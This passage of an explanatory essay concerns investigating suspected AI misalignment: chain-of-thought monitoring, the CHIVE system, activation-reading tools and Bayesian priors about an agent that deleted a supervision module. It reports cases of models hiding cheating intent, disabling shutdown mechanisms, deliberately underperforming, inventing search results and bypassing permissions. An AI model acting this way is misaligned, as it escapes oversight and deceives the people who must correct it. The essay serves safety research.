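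This leaves plenty to find out about the deleted module, such as whether the delay mattered. But the claim that the agent wanted to escape supervision is largely a prediction about what it would do in other situations. The company cares about those situations because it has to decide whether to keep using the agent.

### What silence in the reasoning is worth

If the agent's reasoning never mentions supervision, how strongly this suggests innocence depends partly on the model's training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that penalising a model for writing about its plans to cheat could teach it to hide its intent while continuing to cheat. They therefore recommend against putting strong pressure on a model's written reasoning during training.

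Suppose another agent takes shortcuts in 20% of its runs and never mentions one it didn't take. If it mentions nine in ten of its shortcuts in its reasoning, a trace that mentions none lowers the probability of a shortcut in that run from 20% to about 2%. If training has taught it to mention only six in ten, the same trace lowers the probability only to 9%. An investigator who has only the trace can't tell which of these agents wrote it.

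Reasoning that nobody has penalised can also leave out the cause of a decision. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When they moved the title from the start of the list to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs. In another case, a user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model described a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 runs, and in 27 of the 30 its reasoning did not mention how it would portray him.

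### Testing explanations by what they predict

Karvonen and colleagues found these examples with CHIVE, an automated system for investigating surprising behaviour. They developed it with Anthropic researchers in the company's fellowship programme. Since the true cause of a model's behaviour is usually unknown, they judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model would do if the prompt were different.

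CHIVE first collects 30 responses to each prompt. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. An investigator model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments per behaviour. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs. Finally, a separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation of the behaviour. An investigation costs about $1 to $2. For training data, the researchers used a cheaper version with 10 responses and about 5 to 8 experiments.

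In one investigation, Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program with a function for producing random numbers. The function multiplies its first input by a random fraction, rounds down and adds its second input, so the inputs 10 and 2 give whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma stated a range of 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The programmer had named the inputs "max" and "min". Adding a comment that explained what the inputs did lowered the rate only to about 73%. When the investigator renamed the inputs "upper" and "lower", the rate was about 57%, and with "a" and "b" the mistake occurred in 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

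The system also writes an explanation in ordinary language, but Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if the rate moves by at most 15. The wide gap between these thresholds is sensible because, with 30 responses, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points.

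The same problem limits CHIVE's usefulness after a rare incident. It covers only behaviours that occur in at least 30% of responses, which would have excluded both Kimi's workarounds, at 13%, and a deletion that happens in one run out of a thousand. Investigators could lower the limit by collecting many more responses, or start their reruns partway through the incident.

### Reading activations instead of rerunning the model

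Sometimes investigators can't rerun an incident, perhaps because it involved a website that has since changed. If they still have the model and the transcript, they can examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for this. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural language autoencoder writes a description of an activation, and a sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of labelled features.

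They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript, a behaviour and a proposed edit from a CHIVE investigation, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some trials, Claude could also use one of the tools up to five times. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that an edit that matters gets a higher estimate than one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They then repeated the test with two other models making the predictions. The results for 1,294 claims about Gemma were:

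| Available information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| with activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| with natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| with sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools gave any advantage over reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The tools also did not help with predictions about Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues had another AI model spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

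The tools usually picked up the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which a reader could see in the transcript, but they rarely revealed that one caused the other. Of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only three.

The autoencoder's output could also mislead. In one test, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". Gemma had copied the default value of an unrelated tool, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. The predictor that saw only the transcript noticed the default and gave the right answer. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor that used them wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity.

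These results matter for system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models, because Anthropic uses such tools in its own. In a blog post, Karvonen and colleagues explain why their test doesn't settle whether that use is justified. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are fairly simple, such as coding mistakes. System cards examine more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, and the tools may work better on these. System cards also tend to report what a model believed rather than what would have changed its behaviour, and they can focus on unusually specific or surprising outputs.

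However, Karvonen and colleagues add that such reports often imply something about causes. If a tool suggests that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions, that is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed them had it thought otherwise. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They also want system cards to separate what a tool revealed from what a reader could have learned from the transcript.

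Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report better results. Three of the four researchers behind CHIVE also worked on this paper. The autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation h into a text z, and the other tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average error between h and the recovered version R(z):

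error = ‖ h − R(z) ‖²

The text must therefore carry information about the activation, but this objective doesn't require the text to be true. The descriptions often include false details about the model's input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases resembles the question about the deleted module. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only when Claude wrote the answer, so they concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. The descriptions also suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and an attribution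 graph supported this.

In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions showed that it was fixated on the user really being a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which only the prompt had been translated into English. In a separate benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, AI investigators were better at finding the root cause with the tool than without it.

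The tool also detected signs that a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. These signs were more common in safety tests than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The tool flagged only two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both conversations about designing tests.

These successes don't contradict the CHIVE results. When researchers train a hidden quirk into a model, its activations often contain something absent from the prompt, which a tool can detect. The causes that CHIVE found were already in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the tool added in the published cases. They described four of these cases to two older Claude models without revealing the causes. For every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

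The most promising use of autoencoders in incident analysis may be to check the experiments themselves. One doubt about the Kimi result was that the model might have recognised the review choice as a test. Researchers could use an autoencoder trained for Kimi to look for signs of that suspicion. If they found some, they would still not know whether it affected the choice, but they would have good reason to make the test more realistic and repeat it.

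### Which past incidents should count?

Suppose the results of the company's experiments are four times as likely if the agent was trying to escape supervision as they are if it made a mistake. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of misalignment by four. If the company initially put the probability of misalignment at 5%, the odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, or 17%. If it started at 20%, the odds rise from 1:4 to 4:4, or 50%.

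If stronger safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent $4 million of damage by a misaligned agent, they are worth buying when the probability of misalignment exceeds 25%. Two managers could agree about every experiment and still disagree about buying the safeguards because they started with different prior probabilities of misalignment.

Taking the prior from earlier incidents raises the reference class problem again. The deletion belongs to the class of all actions that set off the company's monitoring system, most of which may be harmless clean-ups. It also belongs to the much smaller class of actions that weakened supervision, and to the class of actions by this particular model. Misalignment is probably not equally common in all of these classes, and the narrowest may contain no earlier incidents.

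*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of worrying behaviour that turned out to have benign explanations. Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after testers planted defamatory claims about Anthropic in the real ones, apparently because it took the claims for an attack. Some models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, but stopped when told that obeying the shutdown instruction took priority. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a test, often because it read a document about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to underperform.

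The ten benign cases are not evidence for the 5% prior, because they were chosen to show that alarming behaviour can have innocent causes. All ten would be benign however common misalignment was. The post also states that most investigations in the literature found a benign cause, but it gives no count of those that did not.

Even a random sample of ten incidents would be too small to settle the question. If 20% of incidents involved misalignment, about one in nine such samples would contain no misaligned case. Many of the ten cases also come from tests of behaviour that recurred often enough to study, whereas the company's agent acted once, during real work.

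The verdicts are also open to question. One of the ten is about Claude Mythos Preview, which completed tasks by aggressive methods that the user would not have endorsed. The post attributes this to excessive zeal for the user's goals. But if the model knew that the user would object, its behaviour was misalignment by the post's own definition. According to the post, a competent misaligned model would also be expected to act where it has plausible deniability. Investigators would probably record some of those actions as mistakes and so undercount past misalignment.

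The company could build a better reference class by investigating a random sample of its own alarms, including the uninteresting ones, and deciding what counts as misalignment before it starts. That would take a lot of work, and a new model might not behave like the old ones. In the meantime, the company could report the strength of the evidence separately from the prior, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on each.

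The prior matters less when there is enough good evidence. Three independent results, each four times as likely if the agent is misaligned as if it is not, would raise a prior of 5% to 77% and a prior of 20% to 94%, and both managers would then want the safeguards. For this reason, *Model Incrimination* relies on findings that converge across independent experiments. But if the agent recognised all three experiments as tests, the results could all mislead in the same way, and together they might be little stronger as evidence than one result alone.
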